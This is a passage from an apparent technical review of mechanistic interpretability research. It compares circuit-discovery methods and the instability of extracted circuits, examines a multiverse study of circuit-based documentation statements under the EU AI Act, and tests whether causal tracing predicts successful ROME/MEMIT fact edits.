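More than one circuit can pass the same faithfulness test. In the invented model, the order of pruning decided whether {B} or {C} was left. Automatic search algorithms make choices like this thousands of times. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, and a typical circuit keeps a few hundred to about a thousand of them. Two studies from 2026 found circuits that differ in most of their edges but do the same task about equally well. Whether this means that the task has no particular location depends on how the algorithms choose edges and how much overlap to expect.

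### How the algorithms choose edges

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in 2023. It starts with the full model and removes edges one at a time:

1. Visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into a component, replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. All edges removed so far stay corrupted.
3. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.
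4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016, yet the circuits used to choose them had divergences of 0.24 to 0.50. Each test also depends on the removals before it, so the order in which edges are tested can determine which of two interchangeable edges stays.

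EAP and EAP-IG instead score every edge in advance and keep the k highest-scoring ones. This is much faster, since ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it tests. But an edge's score does not depend on which other edges will be removed, so the method can drop both of two interchangeable edges, or keep edges that do not connect the input to the output.

A third approach learns a mask. It gives every edge a number that determines whether the edge is on, and optimizes these numbers together by gradient descent. The loss rewards performance on the task and penalizes the number of edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied two such methods in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Edge Pruning replaces the values on removed edges with corrupted or mean values. DiscoGP replaces them with zeros, and also rewards a circuit if the rest of the model fails without it. Both methods use random numbers during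 the search, so two runs on the same data can produce different circuits.

### ACDC and EAP-IG at the same size

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on a copying task, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target word next. The corrupted prompt replaces the five repeated words with random ones.

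| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same number of edges | Jaccard index of the two | EAP-IG accuracy in a larger circuit (size relative to ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.36 (1.5×) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.49 (2×) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.58 (3×) |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 (3×) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.60 (5×) |

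In the four larger models, the ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that ranking edges independently can leave a disconnected set that does not work as a circuit. They report a single range of overlap with ACDC, 0.28 to 0.60, for EAP and EAP-IG together.

These overlaps are weak evidence about whether a model has several valid circuits, because one circuit in each pair mostly fails. In Pythia-1.4B, the Jaccard index of 0.28 is between a circuit that is right 88% of the time and one that is right 2% of the time. At this size, EAP-IG is the worse method. The larger EAP-IG circuits work to some extent, but their size limits the index. A circuit five times as large as ACDC's would have an index of only 0.20 with it, even if it contained all of ACDC's edges.

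EAP-IG did best on the MIB benchmark, but MIB gives very small circuits little weight and compares the right answer with only one wrong answer. In the copying task, a small circuit has to rank the right word above every other word in the vocabulary.

### Rare words, common words and one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly investigated whether a model copies rare and common words differently. They ran ACDC separately on four bands of word frequency and on a control mixture of all four. They repeated each extraction on three newly generated sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

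Two circuits can overlap by chance, so measured overlap has to be compared with the overlap expected between random circuits. If two random circuits each keep a fraction p of the edges, their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p). The chance column below applies this formula to the average circuit size.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance | Different bands | Same band, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
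| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.763 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.557 | 0.589 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.446 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.465 | 0.478 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.385 |

In Pythia-1.4B, a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit have an overlap index of about 0.37, but two circuits extracted from the same frequency band overlap only slightly more. Word frequency accounts for a difference of only 0.013 to 0.032 in the index, so the low overlap between a rare-word circuit and a common-word circuit does not show that the model uses two mechanisms.

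The circuits also work on one another's prompts. On average, a circuit's accuracy was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower on the other conditions than on its own. Circuits from the same band did equally well on one another's prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02, although in Pythia-1.4B only 21% to 27% of their edges appeared in all three extractions. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one computation. They call differences in structure with no matching difference in function "phantom specialization".

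A control experiment supports this conclusion, because their procedure detected two mechanisms where two existed. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pair. In six of these transformers, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, against 0.14 expected from their sizes, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Because these two mechanisms are very different, the control does not show that the procedure would detect a subtler difference.

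Other parts of the evidence are weaker, because the average over all conditions hides an asymmetry between rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right 92.1% of the time on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were right only 71.7% of the time on the rarer ones. A common-word circuit in this model is therefore a poor substitute for the full model on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, but rare words may also be harder for any circuit.

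Another test started with the edges that all five conditions share and added those said to be specific to one condition. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that condition and by 0.733 on the others. In all five models, the added edges closed the whole accuracy gap between the shared edges and the full circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues define the added edges as those found in only one condition, but they report elsewhere that such edges close almost none of that gap. The results would be consistent if the test had added every edge in a circuit that is not shared by all five conditions. The test would then repeat the comparison of whole circuits and would not be independent evidence.

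They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output matched the swapped-in answer at least 94% of the time. The swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M. By then the stream probably contains the answer, so the swap would succeed even if different earlier components had produced it.

The circuits have more in common than their pairwise overlap suggests. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the performance gap between the edges found in all five and the full circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the answer were among the components shared by every condition. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a noun: the edges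 that most circuits shared recovered nearly all of the accuracy. For these tasks, repeated extraction locates a stable group of edges, although any single circuit also includes edges that vary between extractions.

### Searching for circuits that avoid one another

Chen and colleagues went further by searching for circuits with as little in common as possible. They first ran DiscoGP on GPT-2 small to obtain one circuit, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges:

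overlap penalty = (1/|E|) × (sum of σ(lₑ) over the edges e already used)

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model, lₑ is the adjustable number for edge e, and σ converts lₑ to a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how likely the edge is to be on. On the IOI task, this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. On eight further benchmarks, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits had accuracies of 91% to 100% and Jaccard indices of 0.05 to 0.11.

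Without the penalty, two runs from different random starts overlapped considerably more, with an index of 0.185 on IOI and 0.20 to 0.26 on the other benchmarks. Searching with the penalty therefore finds circuits that an ordinary search would probably miss. This is evidence that such circuits exist, but it does not show that standard methods normally disagree this much.

Chen and colleagues could not apply the penalty to other algorithms in the same way, so they varied something else in each:

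- For ACDC, they changed the order in which it visits the heads within a layer. With corrupted-prompt values, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of these appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 appeared in every run.
- For EAP, they changed only the names in the IOI prompts. Overlap fell as they kept more edges, but the circuits did the task relatively poorly.
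- For Edge Pruning, they changed the random start and the loss. When the circuit only had to get the task right, the lowest index between two IOI circuits was 0.064. When it had to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest index was 0.340.

The ACDC result is the clearest sign that the algorithm itself can determine which of several circuits is found, since the heads in a layer have no natural order. But it is milder than the DiscoGP result, because about half of each circuit stayed the same when the removed edges carried values from the corrupted prompt. The Edge Pruning result suggests that part of the variety comes from a loose definition of success, because many more circuits can pick the right one of two names than can reproduce the model's whole output.

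Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that different circuits should be expected for the same task. The proof assumes that each edge adds a fixed contribution to the output on each prompt. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same output. With enough circuits, two that produce nearly the same output must also have little overlap.

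This argument does not explain the experiments, because it shows that two circuits agree with each other but only assumes that they also agree with the full model. The counting also fails for a test of realistic size. The proof counts one edge per head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Its upper limit on the number of distinguishable outputs is at least 2ᴰ, where D is the number of output values across all prompts. With 156 or more prompts, this limit exceeds the number of circuits, so the proof can no longer guarantee that two circuits agree.

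### Sampling noise and several valid answers

Circuits can also differ because the analyst used too few prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of ablating each edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. These measurements have no approximation error, so the variation reflects real differences between prompts. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, which suggests that the estimates add noise of their own.

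Averaging over more prompts reduces both kinds of variation. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of an average over n prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 5% of the mean for a typical exact score and 10% for an estimate whose standard deviation equals its mean. When the prompts change, edges with large effects should therefore stay in the circuit, but edges near the cut-off can enter or leave it, and a large model may have many of these.

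To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts at random with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrasing average is not fully comparable with the others because it leaves out subject-verb agreement. The resampled circuits also disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so many of them were not valid circuits.

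For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven variants of EAP and EAP-IG produced circuits with 3 to 12 edges, and some pairs had almost nothing in common. This low overlap calls for caution because every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The Greater-Than comparison is more informative because six of the seven circuits had an error of about 20%. Two of these six, with 10 and 28 edges, had a Jaccard index of only 0.086.

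Méloux and colleagues caution that instability does not prove that several answers are valid, since some of it could disappear with more data or better estimates. They suggest that researchers report how much a circuit changes under resampling, and tentatively propose an average index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling it stable. A single minimum is hard to justify when the chance level ranges from 0.01 to 0.18, as it does in the Pythia models.

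Small networks provide cleaner evidence that several circuits can be valid for the same task. In 2025, Méloux and three colleagues trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true", and enumerated all the candidate explanations. As Bayat Makou and colleagues recount, Méloux's team found several circuits with no errors in the same network, and the number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Neither sampling noise nor a poor search algorithm can explain this, because the team considered every candidate and a Boolean function has few enough inputs to test them all. Perfect accuracy therefore does not always identify a single circuit. The result does not show how many circuits a language model has for a given task, or whether a stricter test would eliminate most of them.

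### What a low overlap implies

Chen and colleagues describe the index of 0.041 for their two IOI circuits as close to chance. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges and have an index of 0.019. The actual circuits shared 96, about twice as many, even though the search penalized every shared edge.

A difference in size can make two circuits look more different than they are. In the Greater-Than comparison, the 10-edge and 28-edge circuits share 3 edges, which is 30% of the smaller circuit, but their index is only 0.086. The index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one would avoid this problem.

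The index also depends on how many circuits are compared. Adding a circuit can't increase the number of edges common to all or reduce the total number of edges, so the index can only stay the same or fall. Chen and colleagues found 20 IOI circuits with the overlap penalty. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 11 appeared in all 20, for an index of 0.0015. They take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and the 11 edges alone produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

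Three of the 11 edges alone give an accuracy of 86.7%. They form a path from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three is indispensable. When they excluded all three from the search, they could not find a good circuit for IOI as a whole, although they did find one for each of the two possible name orders. The 20 circuits therefore had very few edges in common, but those included some that mattered a great deal to the task.

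This path is probably not how GPT-2 small normally solves the task. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the score of names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, it receives information about what to copy but none about where to attend, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly. The repeated name then counts twice, so its score falls further than the other name's, which leaves the right answer ahead. If so, the search found a shortcut that works only with the rest of the model switched off. A circuit can pass an accuracy test in isolation without showing what the intact model does.

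Overlap also depends on whether the analyst compares edges or components. The two IOI circuits have an index of 0.041 for edges but 0.64 for components. The higher figure is weak evidence of a shared location, because the circuits include 68% and 73% of all components, and random selections of those sizes would have an index of about 0.54. Tests based on components can also make a circuit look better than it is. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of the universally shared core rose by 0.85 when Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of its components instead of only the edges ACDC had selected.

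Low overlap could still mean that the model has redundant mechanisms, each able to do the task without the others. Chen and colleagues favour a similar view and distinguish it from backup heads, which become active only after damage. If the two circuits are redundant, removing one should do no harm, as with B and C in the invented model. But removing the 1,158-edge IOI circuit lowers accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit once the first is gone. DiscoGP also selects for this drop in accuracy, because it rewards circuits whose removal breaks the model.

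Similarly, removing any one of the 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so the rest of the model could not compensate. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore claim that several sets of edges can reproduce the behaviour, but leave open whether the model contains several independent pathways. They say that answering this question would require ablating several circuits in the same model and comparing the effects.

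## An audit statement tested across 15,840 analysis settings

Differences between circuits matter in practice when someone has to rely on one of them. A single-author, preregistered study from August 2026 measures how often two competent analysts would produce different statements about the same model when documenting it under the EU's AI Act. Both hypothetical analysts use the same tool, and each picks settings that researchers have already used in published code.

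### What the Act asks for

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must draw up technical documentation before putting a system on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must give authorities and notified bodies (organizations that assess whether products meet EU rules) enough information to check that the system complies. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), applies these duties from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product legislation.

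The August study describes the documentation as an account of how a system reaches its decisions, but the legal wording is looser. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" among the required design specifications, along with the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimize. Other entries cover technical measures that help deployers, the organizations using the system, to interpret its outputs. *Article 13*, as worded on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret an output and use it appropriately. People affected by certain decisions also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the duty to provide it on the deployer.

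None of these provisions mentions circuits or layers. A provider could plausibly describe a system's general logic without locating anything inside the model. The study therefore tests evidence a provider might choose to submit, not evidence the Act requires. The standard for adequate evidence is unsettled. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) describe a persistent gap between explanation methods and the Act's requirements, which leaves practitioners without clear guidance on how to comply.

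### From a setting to a statement

The study tests GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using Miller and colleagues' AutoCircuit library. It varies seven analytic choices, including the metric, the replacement value for ablated activations, the search objective and the random seed. Every option comes from a published implementation, and there are 15,840 settings when every combination is counted. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis, in which the researcher analyses the data in every defensible way and reports the spread of results. The author fixed the plan in a timestamped public record before starting the runs.

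Under each setting, a threshold rule determines the size of the circuit, from 10 to 10,000 edges. A fixed program then converts the circuit into a structured statement that gives a band of layers, such as early or late, and a size class. This step doesn't use a language model, so two statements can't differ only in how they word the same finding.

The flip rate is the share of all pairs of settings whose statements differ. If n_c settings out of N produce statement c, then

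flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose six settings each produce one statement, with three naming early layers, two naming late layers and one naming middle layers. These six statements form 15 pairs. The three early statements form 3 matching pairs and the two late ones form 1, so 4 pairs agree and 11 differ. The flip rate is 11/15, or 73%, although half the settings produce the same statement.

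### How often the statements differ

The real result happens to be almost the same. Of the 15,840 settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, which names early layers, came from 41.1% of those 7,561 settings. The second most common, which names late layers, came from 28.5%. These two statements are paired with each other 2 × 0.411 × 0.285 = 23.4% of the time, so they account for nearly a third of the disagreements.

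The metric matters more than any other single choice in the grid, but 59.4% of pairs would still differ if every analyst used the same metric. Standardizing one setting would therefore not make all the statements agree.

The flip rate gives every surviving combination of settings the same weight, but real analysts often keep a tool's default settings or copy those of an earlier paper, so the rate isn't the probability that two of them would disagree. The surviving combinations are also an uneven sample of the grid, since 52.3% of all combinations produced no usable circuit and one metric dominates the rest. Some of these failures reflect the software more than the model. For example, one of the seven documented search objectives doesn't run on the library's own standard task.

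The library lacks some defensible options, such as the optimal ablation of Li and Janson. The author concludes that the measured flip rate is a lower bound, but this doesn't follow, because the rate would fall if most of the added settings produced the early-layer statement.

Not every flip is an error, because analysts who choose different ablations may be answering different questions, as Miller and colleagues argued. This does not explain flips between analysts who differ only in their random seed.

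### The effect of circuit size

Much of the headline figure comes from comparing very small circuits with very large ones. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 have 10 edges, the smallest size, and 2,067 have 10,000, the largest. Pairs with one circuit of each size make up 18% of all pairs. The statement includes a size class, and any sensible set of classes would separate these two sizes, so the statements for these pairs would differ wherever the circuits' edges lie.

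Size also explains much of the low overlap between circuits. The study reports a median Jaccard index of 4% and calls the circuits nearly disjoint. But the smallest and largest circuits differ so much in size that their index cannot exceed 10/10,000, or 0.1%. The same calculation for every combination of sizes shows that about 47% of all pairs could not reach 4%. The mixture of sizes would therefore produce a median close to 4% by itself, so the reported median is weak evidence that the circuits lie in different places.

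Circuit size distorts the pooled figures, so the author also reports the flip rate among circuits of equal size. With size also removed from the statement, this rate is 27.1%. The table breaks it down and adds a comparison with random circuits.

| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
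| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Few of these rows have a rate close to the overall 27.1%. Larger groups contain far more pairs, so the 10-edge and 10,000-edge circuits together supply 89% of the equal-size pairs, and the overall rate is mostly an average of their rates, 45% and 0%. Excluding the two largest circuit sizes would raise the overall rate to about 45%.

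Up to 200 edges, discovered circuits agree with one another more often than random ones do, so the search is detecting something in the model, though its results still depend heavily on the settings. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits agree more often. They nearly always yield the same statement, probably because their edges spread across the layers in much the same way every time. Discovered circuits yield different statements about half the time, which suggests that different settings concentrate the edges in different layers. These rows are better evidence of real disagreement about location than the 73.2% is, though they cover only 928 circuits.

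At 5,000 edges and above, all the statements agree, but random circuits agree just as well. A circuit of 10,000 edges contains nearly a third of the model, and its place in a band of layers may reflect little more than how the model's edges are distributed.

All these figures come from one small model and one task. The author has preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160m, with three random seeds instead of five, but had not run it when the preprint appeared. A second task is still only at the design stage. Larger models have more layers and edges, so statements can differ in more ways, but the author doesn't predict whether the flip rate would rise or fall.

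### Whether the circuits do the same thing

Two analysts could file different statements about circuits that are interchangeable in practice, as Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded their copying circuits were. The August study tests this on its own circuits by recording whether each one gets each prompt right. On average, two circuits are both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

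kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 when two circuits always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The measured score is 0.015, with a chance agreement of about 59.7%. Knowing that one circuit fails on a prompt therefore barely helps predict whether another will. The author concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

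The result is less damaging to Bayat Makou and colleagues than it looks, because many of the circuits in the pool barely work. The circuits' accuracy rises with size, from 51% to 95%. If a circuit counts as right when it scores the correct name above the other one, as is usual for IOI, 51% is about chance. Two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near 0 whatever the intact model does. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for their four larger models kept most of the full model's accuracy. Pooling all the settings shows that passing the study's threshold does not make circuits interchangeable, but it can't show that good circuits differ in what they compute.

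Kappa is also low among the more accurate circuits, never exceeding 0.047 at any size. This is harder to dismiss, but at high accuracy kappa depends on very few prompts. If two circuits are each right on 95 of 100 prompts and fail on the same five, kappa is 1. If their failures don't overlap, they still agree on 90 prompts, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. Someone who cares about average performance would call the circuits interchangeable in both cases, but someone who wants to predict individual failures would do so only in the first.

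The transfer tests used by Bayat Makou and colleagues measure average performance, and they could miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the prompts a circuit came from. Their work also doesn't rule out specialization at particular token positions. The two studies differ in task, model and search method, so each could be right about its own circuits.

A fairer comparison would use circuits for the same task, extracted under different settings, with equal size and equally high accuracy. Comparing their logit differences prompt by prompt would reveal more than counting a handful of failures. Repeating the extraction under a single setting would show how much variation to expect from noise. The claim that the circuits are interchangeable would be much stronger if those from different settings matched one another as closely as these repeats did, and also followed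 the full model's variation from prompt to prompt. If they were equally accurate but departed from the model on different prompts, their differences would matter to an auditor.

The result of comparing statements with behaviour also depends on size. The pooled flip rate exceeds the rate of functional disagreement (39.7%) by 33 percentage points, above the preregistered threshold of 10. But the gap exceeds that threshold at only four of the ten sizes, and at five it is negative, so the circuits' results differ more often than their statements do. The author reports this breakdown and warns that the pooled figure alone would mislead.

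### A criterion for filing

The author proposes a rule for deciding whether a statement is stable enough to file. The provider lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The statement passes at tolerance α if

share of settings that give the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 5%, a statement would pass only if at least 95% of settings agreed. For the early-layer statement, 41.1% agree, so it would need a tolerance of at least 58.9% to pass. This rule is the author's own, and the Act's documentation provisions set no such tolerance.

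The rule would appeal to a regulator because nobody has to decide which setting is correct. But the provider chooses which settings to list, and can raise the share that agree by leaving out those that give a different answer. The rule can also be met by agreement that is uninformative. Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges always produce the same statement, so they would pass at any tolerance. To be usable, the rule would have to require discovered circuits to agree more than random circuits of the same size.

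Whether the statement holds across settings also depends on its wording. "The model chooses the name that appears only once" would hold under every setting here, because it describes the task and mentions no layers. It might be closer to what Annex IV means by general logic, but it would give an auditor no information about the inside of the model.

### Calls for shared standards

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs an organized way to check its own claims. Their main example is two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour in a neural network. Outsiders had no clear way to tell which to believe until a third paper, in 2025, found that each was partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their experimental methods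 differed.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into a paper, and could revise them at any time. Guidelines would develop from these discussions. Software would trace which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn readers when one of them fails. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set minimum requirements, not to serve as a checklist that proves a study correct. They cite a precedent from biology, where researchers agreed on the minimum information to report about gene-expression experiments.

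This is a position paper, and the platform has no users yet. Lan and colleagues leave open who would govern or enforce the guidelines. The multiverse results also suggest that agreeing on standard settings would achieve less than hoped, because statements often still differed once the metric was fixed. Two of the guidelines seem better suited to the problem. One is to repeat activation patching with several sets of prompts and report how the outcome varies. The other is to run a method on a null baseline, such as a random model, and check that its results get worse. In the August study, a null baseline of random circuits revealed that perfect agreement at 5,000 edges meant little.

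## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

Unlike an auditor, who only has to describe a model, someone correcting a false fact has to decide which weights to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that a method for locating where a fact is stored also identifies the best place to edit it. The paper examined causal tracing, the noise-based form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues had used to decide where their own editing method should act. A fact's tracing score at a layer was almost useless for predicting whether an edit at that layer would succeed.

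### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, changes one weight matrix in one MLP block. It treats this matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value vector v for each key vector k, so that Wk = v. The key comes from the last token of the subject and identifies, for example, Lionel Messi. The value carries the associated fact, such as that he plays for FC Barcelona. An edit takes two steps:

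1. Use gradient descent to find a new value, v*, that makes the model answer "Inter Miami" when the block outputs it.
2. Change W so that the same key returns v*.

If k has length 1, the simplest such change is

W′ = W + (v* − v)kᵀ

Because kᵀk = 1, W′k equals v*. A key at right angles to k still returns its old value, because kᵀ times that key is 0. Real keys overlap, so ROME also uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a change that disturbs other facts less.

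MEMIT, a later method from the same group, can insert thousands of facts at once and spreads each change over several consecutive MLP blocks. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, explain that MEMIT first calculates the total change needed at the last of these layers. It then edits the layers in order, dividing the remaining change equally among those not yet edited. With five layers, the first takes a fifth of the change, the second a quarter of the rest, and so on.

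In both methods, the researcher chooses the layers. ROME's default for GPT-J is layer 6, which Meng and colleagues chose from tracing results averaged over many facts.

### Comparing tracing with edit success

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many of them peaked at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 where ROME and MEMIT edit this model successfully. To find out whether tracing predicted success, they compared two scores for each fact at each layer. The first is the fractional tracing effect:

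tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

Here p is the probability of the true answer. For one prompt about the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring the MLP blocks around layer 6 raised it to 0.40, the tracing effect would be (0.40 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.43. Hase and colleagues restored five blocks at a time and kept the largest effect across all tokens.

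The rewrite score measures how much of the possible improvement an edit achieves:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

This time p is the probability of the new, false answer. One edit was meant to make GPT-J place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. If it raised the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.95, the score would be 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested ROME separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). If the best place to edit a fact were the place that stores it, edits at a given layer should work better for facts with a stronger tracing effect there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse for those facts. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

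Regressions on all the layers together led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores (R² = 0.947), the tracing effect alone for 1.6%, and the two together for 94.8%.

The result held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL and for tracing windows of ten layers. It also held when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero, so the distortions that noise can introduce do not explain it. The spread of most facts over many layers does not explain it either, because tracing raised R² by only 0.002 for the 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers.

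### Edits that nearly always succeed

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the rewrite score. If one layer in nine scored near 0 and the others near 1, the standard deviation would be almost exactly that. The R² of 0.947 therefore mostly reflects the failure of edits at layer 28. The correlation of −0.13 is also limited by low variation, since edits at layer 6 averaged 99%.

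Besides ROME and MEMIT, Hase and colleagues used constrained fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by gradient descent but limits how far each can move. They applied it to either one MLP block or five adjacent ones. When these fine-tuning methods and MEMIT inserted false facts, the choice of layer explained 68% to 78% of the variation in edit success. This left more variation for tracing to explain than with ROME, but tracing added at most 0.2 percentage points.

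They also tried four other editing problems, some closer to what tracing does. The table uses the prompt about the university in Madrid, with "Spain" as the true answer. The ranges cover all four editing methods.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | R² from layer alone | Most that tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.677–0.947 | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives under noise | 0.067–0.751 | 0.015 |
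| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.643–0.925 | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise hides the subject | 0.345–0.697 | 0.032 |

Fact Forcing uses the same noised input as tracing, so it is the editing task where tracing should be most likely to predict success. The gain of 0.032 in the share of variation explained came when the editing method was fine-tuning five blocks. The layer alone left 36.6% of the variation unexplained, and tracing accounted for about 9% of that remainder. The relationship is real, but editing a model's response to a noised prompt has no practical use.

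Other measures of success are also less affected by ROME's high scores. The paraphrase score measures whether the new answer appears when the prompt is reworded. For false facts inserted with ROME, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in this score, and tracing added 2.4 points. The neighbourhood score measures whether an edit about Paris, say, leaves answers about Marseille unchanged. Tracing never added more than 2 points for this score. At most layers, the average of the three scores fell somewhat as ROME's tracing effect rose, so even these small gains do not mean that stronger tracing goes with better edits.

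ROME's ceiling therefore weakens the headline figures but not the conclusion that tracing an individual fact is a poor guide to where to edit it. The regressions are less informative about tracing averaged over many facts, which Meng and colleagues used to choose layer 6. When a regression includes the layer as a category, that category accounts for any match between a layer's average tracing effect and its average edit success.

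Unreliable tracing scores could also weaken the correlation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts, reports that the layer identified by tracing changes with the prompt's wording. Tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. These are only a few examples, but the variation matters because an editor needs one layer that works for every wording.

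### Carrying a fact and overriding it

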